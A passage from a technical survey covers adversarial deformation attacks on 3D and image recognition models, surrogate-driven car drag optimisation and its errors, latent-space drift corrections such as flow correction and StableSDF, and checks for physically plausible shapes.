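IF-Defense therefore still stops most attacks on PointNet, with Mani-ADV the clear exception, but it protects newer classifiers less well. On one that uses attention, CageAttack succeeded in 71.6% of cases despite the defence. IF-Defense's decoder pulls clouds towards plausible objects, so it is unlikely to undo a deformation whose result is already plausible. Mani-ADV probably succeeds instead because it distorts the object too much for the decoder to recover the original. When ten people chose the most plausible of five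 altered versions of an object, they picked Mani-ADV's 9.3% of the time and CageAttack's 64.0%.

The high transfer rates call for some caution because Tang and colleagues set every attack to its highest success rate instead of giving all of them the same limit on displacement. Part of the advantage may therefore come from larger changes. *Topo-ADV* (2026) uses a common limit and reports much lower transfer rates from DGCNN to PointNet, with 9.2% for 3D-ADV (24.0% in Tang and colleagues' tests) and 21.2% for its own method. Smoothness alone does not guarantee transfer either, as HiT-ADV shows. Even CageAttack transferred from PointNet to PointMLP, another recent classifier, in only 20.5% of cases.

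Tang and colleagues also printed some of their objects and scanned them again. Some still fooled PointNet, but the researchers give no success rate.

### Fourier contours

A closed curve in the plane has its own low-frequency description. Wang, Yong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Fourier shapes to probe the geometric world of deep neural networks*, treat the plane as the complex numbers and write the curve as

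F(t) = Σₖ cₖ e^{ikt}, with k from −K to K and t from 0 to 2π

With c₁ = 1 and all other coefficients zero, the curve is the unit circle. Adding c₋₁ = 0.3 gives an ellipse with half-axes of 1.3 and 0.7. Higher terms add lobes and finer detail. Each coefficient is a complex number, so K = 10 gives 42 real numbers to optimise.

To turn the curve into an image, the program computes the winding number of every pixel, which is the number of times the curve goes around it. For a simple curve, this is 1 inside and 0 outside. The exact winding number has no useful gradient because it changes only when the curve passes over the pixel, so the program approximates it with a sum over sample points. This blurs the jump into a narrow band along the curve. SDF renderers also widen silhouettes to get a useful gradient.

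The attack draws the shape as a plain white patch on a person in a photograph and adjusts the coefficients until the detector YOLOv3 misses the person. In one example, the detector's confidence fell to 15.9%, while a rectangle, an ellipse, a triangle and a star of similar area left it between 93% and 95%. Over 140 photographs, the attack grew stronger as K increased. The comparison with simple shapes rules out area as the explanation, but unlike a compact shape, a branching one can cover parts of the head, arms and legs at once. Random Fourier shapes of the same complexity would have been a better comparison.

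Two penalties keep the outline simple. The amplitudes of the circle and ellipse terms must total at least twice those of all higher terms combined, and no higher term's amplitude may exceed a quarter of the circle and ellipse total. The curve can still cross itself, and when it does, the program counts every region with a non-zero winding number as inside. One could cut the resulting patch from card, but nobody has tested one in front of a camera.

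Wang and colleagues propose an extension to 3D that uses a Fourier series on the sphere. The series' terms are the sphere's Laplacian eigenfunctions, so the search would deform a sphere by low-frequency displacement and could not open a hole.

### Deformed cars as training data

Lehner, Gasperini and colleagues (2023), in *3D Adversarial Augmentations for Robust Out-of-Domain Predictions*, use deformation to improve a detector. They fill a standard car-sized box with a grid of 1,656 arrows, 20 centimetres apart, and stretch the box to fit each car in the KITTI dataset. Every laser point then follows a weighted average of its two nearest arrows, but only along its own ray:

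r = (v·e) e

where v is the arrow and e the ray's direction. An arrow that points sideways to the ray has no effect. No arrow may be longer than 30 centimetres. The search adjusts the arrows to lower a detector's confidence over the whole training set, with the same loss as SHIFT3D. The team then trains a new detector on scenes in which one car is deformed in this way.

PointPillars, trained on KITTI and tested on Waymo without further training, improved from an average precision of 40.9 to 44.6. This test required an IoU of only 0.5, so the figures aren't comparable with those in earlier sections. A second detector improved by 13%. On simulated cars that were both unusual and damaged, PointPillars improved from 22.5 to 30.4. Its results on KITTI stayed the same. These gains are more useful than those in SHIFT3D's fine-tuning pilot because the test cars didn't come from the search.

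Attacks that fit a separate displacement to every point of every car hid 96% to nearly 100% of the cars, compared with 63% for the shared arrows, but they made worse training data. Training on them slightly lowered the detector's result on Waymo. The researchers think such cars are too unlike real ones to teach the detector anything useful.

The gain depends on the number of grids, a choice that a developer could not easily check in advance. Lehner and colleagues use 12, one for each range of viewing angles. With a single grid or with 360, the improvement on Waymo disappeared. A much simpler method, rescaling the training cars to the average size of cars in the Waymo data, did better and raised the precision there to 49.3. Combining both methods raised it to 51.3. Rescaling requires knowledge of the new dataset, while the arrows do not, but the result suggests that much of the difficulty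 came from the size of American cars.

The method also helped a network that assigns a class to every laser point, raising its average overlap with the correct labels on Waymo from 29.4% to 37.7%. But on the original dataset, the network's score for bicycles dropped from 47.2% to 33.4%.

### Comparison with SDF search

| Method | What stays fixed | What limits the change | Is there a solid object? |
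|---|---|---|---|
| Moving single points | number of points | Chamfer, Hausdorff or total displacement | usually not |
| Low-frequency displacement | triangles and fine detail | number of patterns, distances between neighbours | yes, if the surface doesn't fold |
| Cage | each point's weights | movement of the cage's corners | yes, if the deformation doesn't fold |
| Fourier contour | a single closed curve | size of the higher terms | a flat patch |
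| Arrows along rays | rays and number of points | 30 centimetres | only for one viewpoint |
| SDF search | the decoder | distance or range in the latent code | yes, though it may have loose pieces |

Each range of viewing angles has its own grid of arrows, so a car driving past the sensor would change shape as it passed from one range to the next. This is not a problem in training data, where each scan is used separately, but such a deformation could not be built into a real car.

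Low-frequency displacement and cages are the closest to an SDF search. All three change the whole surface using a limited number of parameters, and their results can be built. As with mesh attacks, smoothness alone doesn't keep a car looking like a car, since a car bent into an arc can still be smooth. Unlike a smooth displacement, which can only reshape existing parts, an SDF decoder can add new ones, such as a spoiler.

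## Car bodies optimised against a learned drag predictor

An engineer who wants a car with less air drag can run almost the same search as in the earlier sections, changing the car's latent code until a neural network predicts lower drag. The earlier searches succeed when the model's output is wrong, but here a wrong prediction is a failure. The new shape may be a better car, or the network's prediction for it may be too low. The engineer can check by simulating the airflow around the final shape and comparing the result with the prediction.

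### From latent code to predicted drag

Most of a car's drag comes from air pressure on its surface. If x runs from the front of the car to the back, the pressure drag is

D = −∫ p nₓ dS

where p is the pressure and nₓ is the x-component of the outward normal. At the nose nₓ is −1, so high pressure there adds drag. At the tail it is +1, so low pressure there adds drag too. Take a box whose front and back each measure 2 square metres. If the pressure is 100 pascals above that of the surrounding air at the front and 40 below it at the back, the drag is 200 + 80 = 280 newtons. Engineers usually divide this force by ½ρU²A, where ρ is the density of the air, U its speed and A the frontal area, to get the drag coefficient. At 15 metres per second, the coefficient of this box is about 1.05. The cars in this section have coefficients of around 0.3.

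The pressure has to come from a flow simulation, and a search needs a new value at every step. In the MeshSDF experiment of Remelli and colleagues, each run of the simulator OpenFOAM took about 20 minutes. Adjoint methods can compute gradients from such a simulation, but they also need a new run at every step. Researchers therefore simulate many cars in advance and train a surrogate model to predict the pressure from the shape.

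Each step of the search then follows the MeshSDF procedure, with the surrogate as the downstream model. The program extracts a mesh from the decoder's field, uses the surrogate to predict the pressure on it, and sums the pressure to get the drag. It then uses the MeshSDF gradient to backpropagate from the drag to the latent code.

### Errors that the search can exploit

The predicted drag of a code z is the true drag plus an error:

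D̂(z) = D(z) + e(z)

Gradient descent lowers the predicted drag, which is the true drag plus the surrogate's error. It therefore moves towards cars with less drag and also towards cars whose drag the surrogate underestimates, and the surrogate's gradient doesn't separate the two effects.

Even without gradients, choosing the lowest prediction favours designs whose drag the surrogate underestimates. Suppose 100 designs all have a true drag coefficient of 0.30, and the surrogate's errors are random with a standard deviation of 0.01. The lowest of the 100 predictions will on average be about 0.275, a false improvement of 8%. A gradient search can produce a much larger false improvement, because it changes the shape in ways that lower the prediction, even if they only increase the error, and can leave the range of shapes on which anyone has measured the surrogate's accuracy.

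With more variables, the optimiser can combine more of the predictor's errors. If moving one mesh coordinate by a millimetre wrongly lowered the predicted drag coefficient by 0.000003, nobody would notice. Moving 100,000 coordinates, each with the same effect, would lower it by 0.3, which is the entire drag coefficient of an ordinary car.

### Eight cars in 2020

Remelli and colleagues took cars from ShapeNet, removed their interiors and selected 1,400 suitable for simulation. At 20 minutes each, simulating all of them takes about 19 days on a single machine. They used the results to train the surrogate, and trained a DeepSDF decoder with 256-number codes on the same cars. They then optimised eight randomly chosen cars, once with each of five sets of variables, and simulated the final shapes. Every search began from the decoder's reconstruction of the car, so all five searches for a given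 car started from the same mesh.

| What the search varied | Number of variables | Simulated objective, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| Every vertex separately | about 100,000 | simulation did not converge |
| Length, width and height | 3 | 0.931 ± 0.014 |
| Hand-made deformation formula | 21 | 0.844 ± 0.171 |
| Grid of control points | about 332 | 0.841 ± 0.203 |
| SDF latent code | 256 | 0.675 ± 0.167 |

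The vertex search lowered the predicted drag, but Remelli and colleagues describe its designs as unrealistic and "akin to adversarial attacks". The simulations didn't converge, so these shapes have no simulated drag and the size of the surrogate's error is unknown. The two hand-made parameterisations gave usable shapes but sheared the wheels, because neither contains any information about what a wheel is.

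The latent code has nearly as many variables as the grid of control points but did better, so the results depend on how the variables can change the shape as well as how many there are. The size of the advantage is uncertain because there were only eight cars. The difference of 0.17 has a standard error of about 0.09 if the two sets of results are treated as independent. All methods started from the same eight cars, so comparing them car by car could be more precise, but the published averages don't allow this.

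The objective also rewards small cars because it uses the drag force without dividing by the frontal area. A car that becomes 10% narrower and 10% lower improves by 19% even if its drag coefficient stays the same. The researchers added soft constraints that reserve space for the driver and the engine, to stop the car from shrinking to a point. They don't report how the frontal area changed, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from better streamlining.

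A second penalty kept the code close to known cars. At first the researchers penalised the length of the code, which prevented most unrealistic shapes but left some coarse and noisy. They replaced this with the average squared distance to the ten nearest codes from the training set:

0.2 × (1/10) Σᵢ |z − zᵢ|²

Each gradient descent step on this penalty moves the code towards the mean of the ten codes. The ten nearest cars change as the code moves, so it can travel a long way through regions with many training cars, whereas SHIFT3D's penalty keeps the code near its starting point. Remelli and colleagues accept that their penalty limits exploration in exchange for more realistic results. Different starting cars also led to different final shapes, which they attribute to local minima.

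Because the published results are simulated, they show that the search found real reductions in drag. But the study doesn't list the surrogate's predictions for the same eight cars, so readers can't tell how much of the predicted improvement was lost in simulation.

### Manifold drift

Only a small part of the latent space holds valid codes, meaning those that decode to real cars. Suppose, as a simplification, that a code is valid only if each of its numbers lies in a certain half of its range. About one code in a thousand is then valid if codes have ten numbers, and about one in 10⁷⁷ if they have 256. A search that isn't constrained to stay near valid codes will soon leave them, which is the manifold drift that Seiler and colleagues set out to prevent.

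A two-dimensional example shows how this happens. Let the valid codes form a circle of radius 1, and let the objective improve towards the right. A search starts at the top of the circle, (0, 1), and its first step of 0.5 takes it to (0.5, 1), which is 0.12 outside the circle. The next step takes it to (1, 1), which is 0.41 outside, and later steps take it further away, so it never reaches the best valid code, (1, 0). If the program moved the code back to the nearest point on the circle after every step, the search would follow the circle to (1, 0).

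A penalty on the distance from the start shortens the path but doesn't make it follow the circle. Drift also makes a learned surrogate less reliable, because the surrogate has never been trained on the resulting shapes. If it underestimates their drag, the search moves even farther in that direction.

### Flow-Corrected Shape Optimization

The method of Seiler and colleagues, published in August 2026, alternates between improving the objective and returning the code to valid shapes. The second part uses flow matching, a way to train a network that turns random noise into realistic data. Training takes a valid code z₁ and a random vector z₀ and draws a straight line between them:

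zₜ = (1 − t) z₀ + t z₁

At t = 0 the point is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the valid code. The network's only inputs are the point zₜ and the time t, and it learns to predict the direction z₁ − z₀. Many lines pass near the same point, so it learns their average direction. To generate a new shape, the program starts from noise and follows the predicted directions in small steps until t = 1.

The optimiser starts this process near the end. For cars, one cycle consists of four steps:

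1. Take 20 ordinary gradient steps on the latent code to lower the predicted drag.
2. Record the predicted drag coefficient c of the result.
3. Mix the code with noise, using 80% of the code and 20% of a random vector.
4. Follow the flow from t = 0.8 to t = 1 in 20 small steps, with c as an extra input, to get the code for the next cycle.

The added noise hides small deviations. If the gradient steps have pushed one number in the code 0.1 away from any valid value, mixing reduces this to 0.08, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. The flow can hardly detect the deviation, so it fills in a value typical of real cars. Large features survive because they involve many numbers at once. More noise would remove more of the drift, but also more of the original car.

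The recorded value c prevents the flow from undoing the improvement. During training, the network received each car's code and drag coefficient, so it learned what cars with different drag look like. Given c, it moves the code towards a valid car with about the drag that the gradient steps had reached. In a test on chairs with volume in place of drag, this guidance reduced the average number of epochs (training-style passes) from 738 to 335. All chairs reached the target within 1,000 epochs with guidance, compared with 70% without it.

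However, the drag coefficient c comes from the surrogate. If the gradient steps lowered the prediction by exploiting an error, the flow receives a value that is too low and corrects the shape towards a car with that drag. When c is lower than the coefficient of any training car, the network must extrapolate. The correction can therefore keep the shape realistic while the predicted drag is still wrong.

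For large pretrained models that don't accept such an input, the researchers guide the flow with the gradient of the objective instead. They used this version with Hunyuan3D to make furniture stiffer.

### The Fréchet distance

To measure whether the results still look realistic, Seiler and colleagues compare a set of optimised shapes with a set of ordinary ones. They draw each shape from ten directions and pass the images through Inception, an image-recognition network, which describes each image by a list of features. For each set they compute the mean μ of the features and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how the features vary together. With r for the reference shapes and o for the optimised ones, the Fréchet distance is

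F = |μᵣ − μₒ|² + Tr( Σᵣ + Σₒ − 2(Σᵣ Σₒ)^½ )

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, this becomes (μᵣ − μₒ)² + (σᵣ − σₒ)², where σ is the standard deviation. If the feature has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 among ordinary chairs, and a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1 among optimised ones, the distance is 1 + 1 = 2. The second term matters because an optimiser that turned every car into the same smooth, average car could keep the mean almost unchanged while losing all variety.

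The score describes a whole set, so a few broken shapes among 100 can go unnoticed. It also counts every difference from the reference set as a defect. A chair with 70% less material should look different from an ordinary chair, so the best possible score is above zero by an unknown amount. The researchers compared all methods at the same reduction in the objective, so that a method couldn't look realistic just by changing the shape less. They also recomputed the score with two other networks, one of which uses 3D points instead of images.

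### Lighter chairs and sleeker cars

The first test reduces the volume of 100 chairs by 70%. The program estimates volume directly from the SDF by checking which points of a 64 × 64 × 64 grid lie inside the chair. The test uses no surrogate, so unrealistic results must come from drift or from the objective itself, since removing a chair's legs reduces its volume.

The researchers ran the test with two decoders, DeepSDF, which uses 256 numbers per code, and 3DShape2VecSet, which uses 2,048. The car tests use only 3DShape2VecSet. Lower scores are better. Chair and car scores are not comparable because their reference sets differ.

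| Method | Chairs, DeepSDF | Chairs, larger decoder | Cars, 10% less drag | Cars, 30% less drag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 47.37 | 88.12 | 84.88 | 106.26 |
| Guided flow without gradient phase | 43.67 | 43.14 | 83.43 | 100.20 |
| ICTM | 43.65 | 91.71 | 74.87 | 101.73 |
| D-Flow | 36.29 | 56.92 | 72.33 | 108.79 |
| SGO | 42.08 | 32.73 | 78.26 | 107.72 |
| Flow-Corrected Shape Optimization | 41.12 | 31.76 | 62.42 | 89.08 |

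ICTM adds further correction terms to a guided flow. D-Flow optimises the noise from which the flow starts, and SGO is gradient descent with a penalty for improbable codes. The gradient descent in the first row also has a penalty, on squared distance from the starting code, but it still scores poorly with the larger decoder, so a distance penalty doesn't reliably prevent drift.

With DeepSDF, Seiler and colleagues see no particular benefit from the correction, and D-Flow scores best. With the larger decoder, gradient descent does much worse and the corrected method does better, so the correction lets the search use the larger decoder's extra detail. The experiment doesn't show that the number of variables causes the drift, since the decoders also differ in design. SGO is almost as good as the corrected method on chairs but much worse on cars. The researchers suspect that SGO's penalty can't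 handle the surrogate's complicated gradients.

The car experiment used simulations of 1,036 ShapeNet models. The decoder and the flow were trained on 836 of them, and 100 others were optimised. The corrected method has the best score at both the 10% and 30% drag reductions, but its score worsens as the reduction increases. At 30% it scores 89.08, which is worse than gradient descent at 10%. The uncorrected methods produced over-smoothed bodies, surface defects and missing wheels.

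Optimising a car with the correction took 3 minutes 12 seconds on average, compared with 53 seconds for gradient descent and more than 17 minutes for D-Flow.

### Predicted and simulated drag

Realistic cars can still have a wrongly predicted drag. Seiler and colleagues therefore took 20 cars per method for which the surrogate predicted a 30% reduction, and simulated them in OpenFOAM:

| Method | Simulated reduction | Mean error of the predicted coefficient |
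|---|---|---|
| Flow-Corrected Shape Optimization | 17.35% | 0.041 |
| SGO | 19.27% | 0.045 |
| Guided flow without gradient phase | 20.63% | 0.052 |
| ICTM | 20.98% | 0.049 |

All four methods reduced actual drag, but by much less than predicted. The corrected method achieved 58% of the predicted reduction and ICTM achieved 70%.

The researchers give two reasons for the shortfall. Surrogates are imperfect, and this one predicts only pressure drag, while the simulation also includes the friction of air along the surface. The second reason can't explain much. If pressure drag really fell by 30% and friction stayed the same, the total would fall by 30% times the initial share of pressure in the total. A total reduction of 17.35% would therefore require friction to make up 42% of the initial drag, but the researchers left friction out of the surrogate because it is negligible for cars. Most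 of the shortfall is therefore probably surrogate error. The surrogate overstates the drag reduction, as one would expect after an optimiser has selected for low predictions.

The other methods achieved larger reductions with shapes that no longer work as cars. Some had turned into smooth blobs, and others had absorbed their wheels into the body. These shapes do have less drag, so the surrogate correctly predicted an improvement. The search exploited an objective that rewarded low drag but didn't require wheels. A simulation can't reveal this kind of failure, because it would confirm that a blob has low drag.

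Some simulations also failed, typically because the shape was too distorted to mesh. The study doesn't explain how the averages treat these cases. If it left them out, the averages for methods with many failures describe only their better shapes.

The corrected method has the smallest prediction error, which the researchers suggest is because its cars stay closer to those the surrogate was trained on. This is plausible, but with 20 cars per method, the difference between 0.041 and 0.045 is weak evidence for it. An error of 0.041 is also large in practice. For a car with a drag coefficient of 0.30, it is 14%, which is more than the drag reduction from many design changes.

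### StableSDF: training the decoder with noise

Correcting the code after each round of steps is one way to limit drift. Another is to train the decoder so that small changes of the code do less damage. StableSDF, from May 2026, takes this approach. It is the decoder in the *Geometry-Aware Neural Optimizer* of Sun and colleagues, and it differs from DeepSDF in one step. During training, the program adds a small random vector ε to each shape's code before decoding, and still asks for the distances of the original shape:

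minimise Σᵢ ( E | g(zᵢ + ε, x) − s | + λ|zᵢ|² )

where E is the average over the noise and the sample points. The decoder must therefore produce the right car from a whole neighbourhood of codes.

To see why this makes it less sensitive, suppose the decoder already fits the shape well, so g(zᵢ, x) ≈ s. A small ε then changes the output by about ε·∂g/∂z. If each number in ε has a standard deviation of σ, this change is normally distributed with a standard deviation of σ|∂g/∂z|, and its average size is

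σ √(2/π) |∂g/∂z|

or about 0.8σ|∂g/∂z|. Minimising the loss thus penalises the decoder's sensitivity to the code, without anyone having to compute that sensitivity. The approximation holds for small noise. Sun and colleagues show that the remaining error grows with σ² and with the length of the code.

Making the decoder less sensitive barely changed how accurately it reconstructed cars. The researchers tested four noise levels from 0 to 0.05 on DrivAerNet++, a collection of about 8,000 simulated cars. They measured how many points on the reconstructed and original surfaces lie close to each other, with a score of 1 for a perfect match. The score stayed between 0.911 and 0.912 at every noise level. When they disturbed the code of a finished car, DeepSDF badly deformed the mirrors and door handles, while StableSDF mostly kept them.

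They also optimised the same two cars for 20 steps with each decoder. With DeepSDF, one car's mirrors came away from the body and its rear window warped. The other car's wheels were damaged, and its estate body turned into a fastback, with a roof that slopes down to the tail. StableSDF avoided these changes. The comparison is only visual, with no simulated drag for the DeepSDF versions, and the change to a fastback may well have really reduced drag. The study's fastback started with a drag coefficient of 0.299 and its estate with 0.346.

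### A different gradient and protected mirrors

The optimiser around StableSDF doesn't use the MeshSDF gradient. Its surrogate predicts the pressure at points on the car's surface and receives the latent code as an additional input. The full derivative of the drag has two parts:

dJ/dz = ∂J/∂z + (∂J/∂X)(dX/dz)

where J is the predicted drag and X holds the positions of the surface points. The first part describes how the prediction changes when the code changes and the points stay put. The second describes how it changes because the points move with the surface. The program uses only the first and then moves the points back onto the new surface.

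Sun and colleagues prove that the part they leave out is limited by the decoder's sensitivity, so training with noise also reduces this error. The proof doesn't show how large the error is relative to the part they keep. The search also relies on the surrogate having learned how pressure depends on the code. If the surrogate predicted pressure from the points alone, the gradient would be zero, even though the shape affects the drag.

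The optimiser can hold chosen parts still. The engineer marks points on a mirror, say, and the program computes how the SDF at each of them responds to the code. These responses form the rows of a matrix G. The program then removes from the gradient v every component that would change the marked values:

v′ = (I − G⁺G) v

where I is the identity matrix and G⁺ is the pseudoinverse, a generalised inverse that exists even when G is not square. For a code with two numbers and one marked point whose SDF value responds equally to both, G is (1, 1). A gradient of (3, 1) becomes (1, −1), so raising one number and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the marked value unchanged. This is exact only for very small steps, and errors can build up over a long search. Every independent condition also removes one degree of freedom, so 256 of them would leave a code of 256 numbers unable to change.

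In one test, the mirror kept its shape with this protection but deformed severely and separated from the car without it. A competing method, PhysGen, often lowered drag by shrinking the mirrors or sweeping them back. That probably reduces real drag, but it is of little use to a manufacturer who needs mirrors of a certain size.

### Results with StableSDF

Sun and colleagues checked two optimised cars in OpenFOAM. The drag coefficient fell from 0.346 to 0.323 (6.6%) for the estate and from 0.299 to 0.278 (7.0%) for the fastback. A search of 40 steps took about seven seconds. These reductions are much smaller than the 17.35% of the corrected flow method, but the results come from different cars, and the StableSDF optimiser penalised departures from the original design. A 7% reduction on a detailed car that keeps its mirrors may be more useful to an engineer than a larger reduction on a rough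 one.

Two cars are too few to estimate how often the method works, and the researchers don't give the predicted reductions next to the simulated ones. Their surrogate's pressure predictions have a relative error of about 18% on unseen cars, the best result among the networks they compared. With an error this large, the surrogate alone isn't enough to confirm a 7% improvement. The search could still find one, because errors at different points partly cancel when the program adds up the pressure, and an error that affects the car equally before and after the search cancels in the difference.

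A related test on wing profiles shows how a surrogate can mislead a search. The task was to increase lift while keeping the drag coefficient below 0.02. A separate simulation showed that the StableSDF optimiser raised the ratio of lift to drag from 53.6 to 83.4. An optimiser that used DeepONet, another kind of surrogate, raised the lift, but its design had a drag coefficient of 0.021, above the limit, and the ratio fell to 44.3. The objective heavily penalised designs that exceeded the limit, so DeepONet had probably predicted a drag coefficient below 0.02.

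### What a new simulation can settle

A lower prediction is a real gain if the new shape's simulated drag is lower than the old one's under the same settings. The comparison needs both simulations, because comparing the new car's simulated drag with the old car's predicted drag would mix the improvement with the surrogate's error on the old car. With both, the engineer can calculate how much of the predicted change the simulations confirm. For the corrected flow method, they confirm 17.35 percentage points and leave 12.65 unconfirmed.

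The check takes little time compared with the preparation. At 20 minutes per run, simulating one car before and after the search takes 40 minutes, while simulating all 40 steps would take more than 13 hours. Simulation is also the only check here that measures drag, the quantity the engineer cares about. A good Fréchet score means that the cars look normal, but the predictor can still be badly wrong about the drag of a normal-looking car.

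Simulations also have errors. Sun and colleagues use a steady-flow solver with a standard turbulence model, which approximates the effect of eddies instead of computing them. If a search exploits an error that the surrogate learned from the simulator, checking the result with the same simulator won't reveal it. None of the three studies tested an optimised car in a wind tunnel.

The designs that fail the check are the useful ones for testing the surrogate. Each is an adversarial example with a known correct answer, unlike the altered cars in SHIFT3D, whose correct label is a matter of judgement. Simulating 20 such designs takes less than seven hours, and the results could be added to the surrogate's training data before the next search. None of the three studies reports trying this, so it is unknown how many rounds of search and retraining it would take before the predicted and simulated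 reductions agree.

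## What makes a deformed shape physically plausible

Plausibility covers several requirements, and a shape can meet one while failing another. Some of the optimised cars in the drag experiments had low simulated drag but could not be driven, because their wheels had merged into the body. A plausible shape's field should be close to a true distance function, and the solid should be closed, in one piece and thick enough. The shape should resemble its class and fit its scene. It should also be possible to build, and once built it should stand up and carry a load.

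### A field that measures distance

The gradient of a signed distance function has length 1 almost everywhere. *Implicit Geometric Regularization for Learning Shapes* (2020) turned this property into a training penalty, now usually called the eikonal loss:

L_eik = E ( |∇g(x)| − 1 )²

where E is the average over random points in space. A second term makes the field zero at the measured surface points.

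A field can have zero eikonal loss without being the true distance. On a line with surface points at 0 and 4, the true distance rises to 2 in the middle and falls back to 0. Another function rises to 1.5, dips to 1 in the middle, rises to 1.5 again and then falls to 0. Its slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at three kinks, so its eikonal loss is also zero, but its value in the middle is half the true distance. Weidemaier and colleagues point out that the true distance is the solution with the largest absolute values, and add a penalty that favours large values.

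Gradient descent on the eikonal loss usually ends near a true distance function, but the training can be unstable. *StEik* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) shows that the optimisation approaches an unstable differential equation as the network becomes more expressive. The instability can leave irregular surfaces or lose fine detail, so *StEik* adds another term to counteract it. *Gauss-Newton Natural Gradient Descent for Shape Learning* (2026) still lists numerical instability as a drawback of the eikonal loss.

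A Lipschitz constraint limits how fast a function can change. Coiffier and Béthune (2024), in *1-Lipschitz Neural Distance Fields*, build a network whose slope can never exceed 1. If y is the surface point nearest to x, then g(y) = 0 and

|g(x)| = |g(x) − g(y)| ≤ |x − y|

so the network cannot overestimate the distance to its own surface. If its value at a lamp post is 0.5 metres, the car is at least half a metre away. But it can underestimate: the field 0.5(|x| − 1) satisfies the constraint and gives half the distance to the unit sphere.

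Liu, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Smooth Neural Functions via Lipschitz Regularization*, apply the same idea to the latent code. They want a small constant c for which

|g(z₀, x) − g(z₁, x)| ≤ c |z₀ − z₁|

holds for every pair of codes. For a fully connected network with common activation functions, the product of the sizes of its weight matrices is a valid c. The program gives each layer i a learned upper limit cᵢ on that size and adds α c₁c₂…c_L to the training loss. In one test this slowed training by about 13%.

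The Lipschitz penalty depends only on the network's weights, so it also covers codes not used in training. In a small experiment, Liu and colleagues instead penalised the derivative at two sample codes between a cat and a circle. The network kept the shape constant near those two codes and compressed the change into the interval before the first. The noise in StableSDF's training has a similar limit, because it makes the decoder less sensitive only around the training codes. Lipschitz regularisation avoids this problem, but it guarantees only gradual change, so the shapes between a chair and a table can still be useless as furniture.

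Many current generators don't try to produce a distance far from the surface. TripoSG, a large model that turns images into 3D shapes, outputs a truncated field, which levels off away from the surface. Luo, Conte and colleagues (2026), in *MechFoundry*, describe a system in which an AI agent generates everyday objects and simulates how they deform under load. They use TripoSG's field only to extract a surface and then compute exact distances to it. Their simulation needs these because it converts the distance s into a material density

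φ = ½ ( 1 − tanh(s/ε) )

which is 1 deep inside the object, 0 far outside and ½ at the surface. If the field's slope were 0.5 instead of 1, the soft layer between solid and air would be twice as thick.

### Closed, in one piece and thick enough

A decoder's output is continuous in space, so every path from a point with a negative value to a point with a positive value passes through zero. The zero level set therefore separates inside from outside, and it normally has no open edges. It may not be a clean surface where the gradient is zero. Marching cubes also leaves a hole in the mesh if the solid extends beyond the sampling grid.

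A signed distance function can describe a shape in several separate pieces, such as a chair with a fragment floating beside it. In *Physically-aware Generative Network for 3D Shape Modeling*, Mezghanni, Boulkenafed and colleagues (2021) generated 2,000 chairs with IM-Net, a decoder that predicts whether a point is inside or outside a shape. Only 58.1% of the chairs were in one piece. Ignoring pieces with less than 1% of a chair's vertices raised this to 73.9%, so about a quarter of the chairs had a loose part above that size.

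Their connectivity loss uses persistent homology, a method for tracking pieces as a threshold changes. With an SDF, one raises a threshold from very negative values and watches the region where the field lies below it. An island appears at each local minimum, at some value b, and disappears at a higher value d when it merges with a deeper island. An island with b < 0 < d is a separate piece of the solid. The loss adds up all of these except the main piece:

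L_conn = Σ (dᵢ − bᵢ)

Lowering d fills the gap between two pieces, and raising b removes the loose piece. Each term has a nonzero gradient at only two grid points, one in the gap and one deep inside the loose piece.

Training with this loss and a stability loss raised the share of connected chairs to only 70.9%. Mezghanni and colleagues noticed that the two losses tend to add material. They computed the connectivity loss on a grid with 32 points per side, so it can miss a narrow gap that falls between the samples. *STITCH* (Jignasu, Herron and colleagues, 2024) uses persistent homology to reconstruct a surface in one piece from a sparse scan. MechFoundry deletes small loose pieces, which works for specks but might also remove a table leg that came loose.

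Thickness is easy to test with a true distance function. From a surface point x with outward normal n, step inwards by half the required thickness, h, and check that

s(x − h n) = −h

Suppose walls must be at least 6 millimetres thick. The test moves 3 millimetres inward from each surface point, half the required thickness, and checks that the signed distance there is −3. In a wall 4 millimetres thick, that point is only 1 millimetre from the other side, so the field is −1 and the wall fails. Sharp outer edges also fail, however thick the object is, so the program has to exempt them. The test has to run on the field or on a fine mesh, because a coarse marching-cubes grid can miss a thin wall.

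### Resemblance to a class

The earlier searches kept shapes recognisable in four ways, each of which rules out some good shapes:

| Method | What it ensures | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on code distance (SHIFT3D) | the code stays near the starting car | ordinary cars that happen to be far away |
| Box limits (Adv3D) | no number leaves the training range | cars larger or smaller than any in the training set |
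| Few components (Adv3D) | every shape is a smooth blend | fine detail and rare parts |
| Learned prior (flow correction) | the code looks typical of the training set | good designs unlike any known one |

None of the four checks the object itself.

The loss of expressiveness matters because it may rule out a better design. Sun and colleagues describe two extremes. A few hand-chosen parameters give stable, interpretable updates but cover complex shapes poorly, while a free latent code covers more shapes but easily drifts into implausible ones. A learned prior is meant to keep the larger space but limit the search to plausible shapes.

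Seiler and colleagues tested this on furniture with Hunyuan3D, using stiffness as the objective. Once every method had halved how much the tables deformed under load, the tables from plain gradient descent had a Fréchet distance of 81.5 from ordinary tables, compared with 50.0 for those from the flow-corrected search. Gradient descent distorted whole objects, whereas the corrected search mostly thickened the parts under load. The corrected search sometimes left small artefacts when the stiffness target was ambitious.

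A generated chair's resemblance to known chairs barely predicts whether it will stand. Mezghanni and colleagues took generated chairs, half of them stable, and tried to pick out the stable ones by their distance to the nearest known chair. This was right 51% of the time for IM-Net's chairs and 53% for another generator's, compared with 50% for guessing. A network trained on simulated stability was right 96% and 99% of the time, respectively. That network had an obvious advantage, as the researchers acknowledge, but the near-chance results for resemblance are striking even without the comparison.

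### Fitting the scene

To test for overlap, a program converts each point q of the recorded scene into the object's own coordinates, q′, and requires s(q′) ≥ 0. SHIFT3D's placement rules use a check like this. The check covers only points the sensor recorded. A laser scan of a parked car contains only its near side, so an inserted car could overlap the far side and still pass. If both objects have distance functions, the program can look for any point where both are negative, which also covers the hidden sides.

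A truncated signed distance field is enough to detect overlap because its sign is correct. It can't measure clearances larger than its cut-off because it stores the same value for all of them.

A rigid object standing still on flat ground normally touches it in at least three places that do not lie on one line, and for a car these should be on the wheels. A test that checks only whether the shape touches the ground would accept a car resting on its front bumper with all four wheels in the air.

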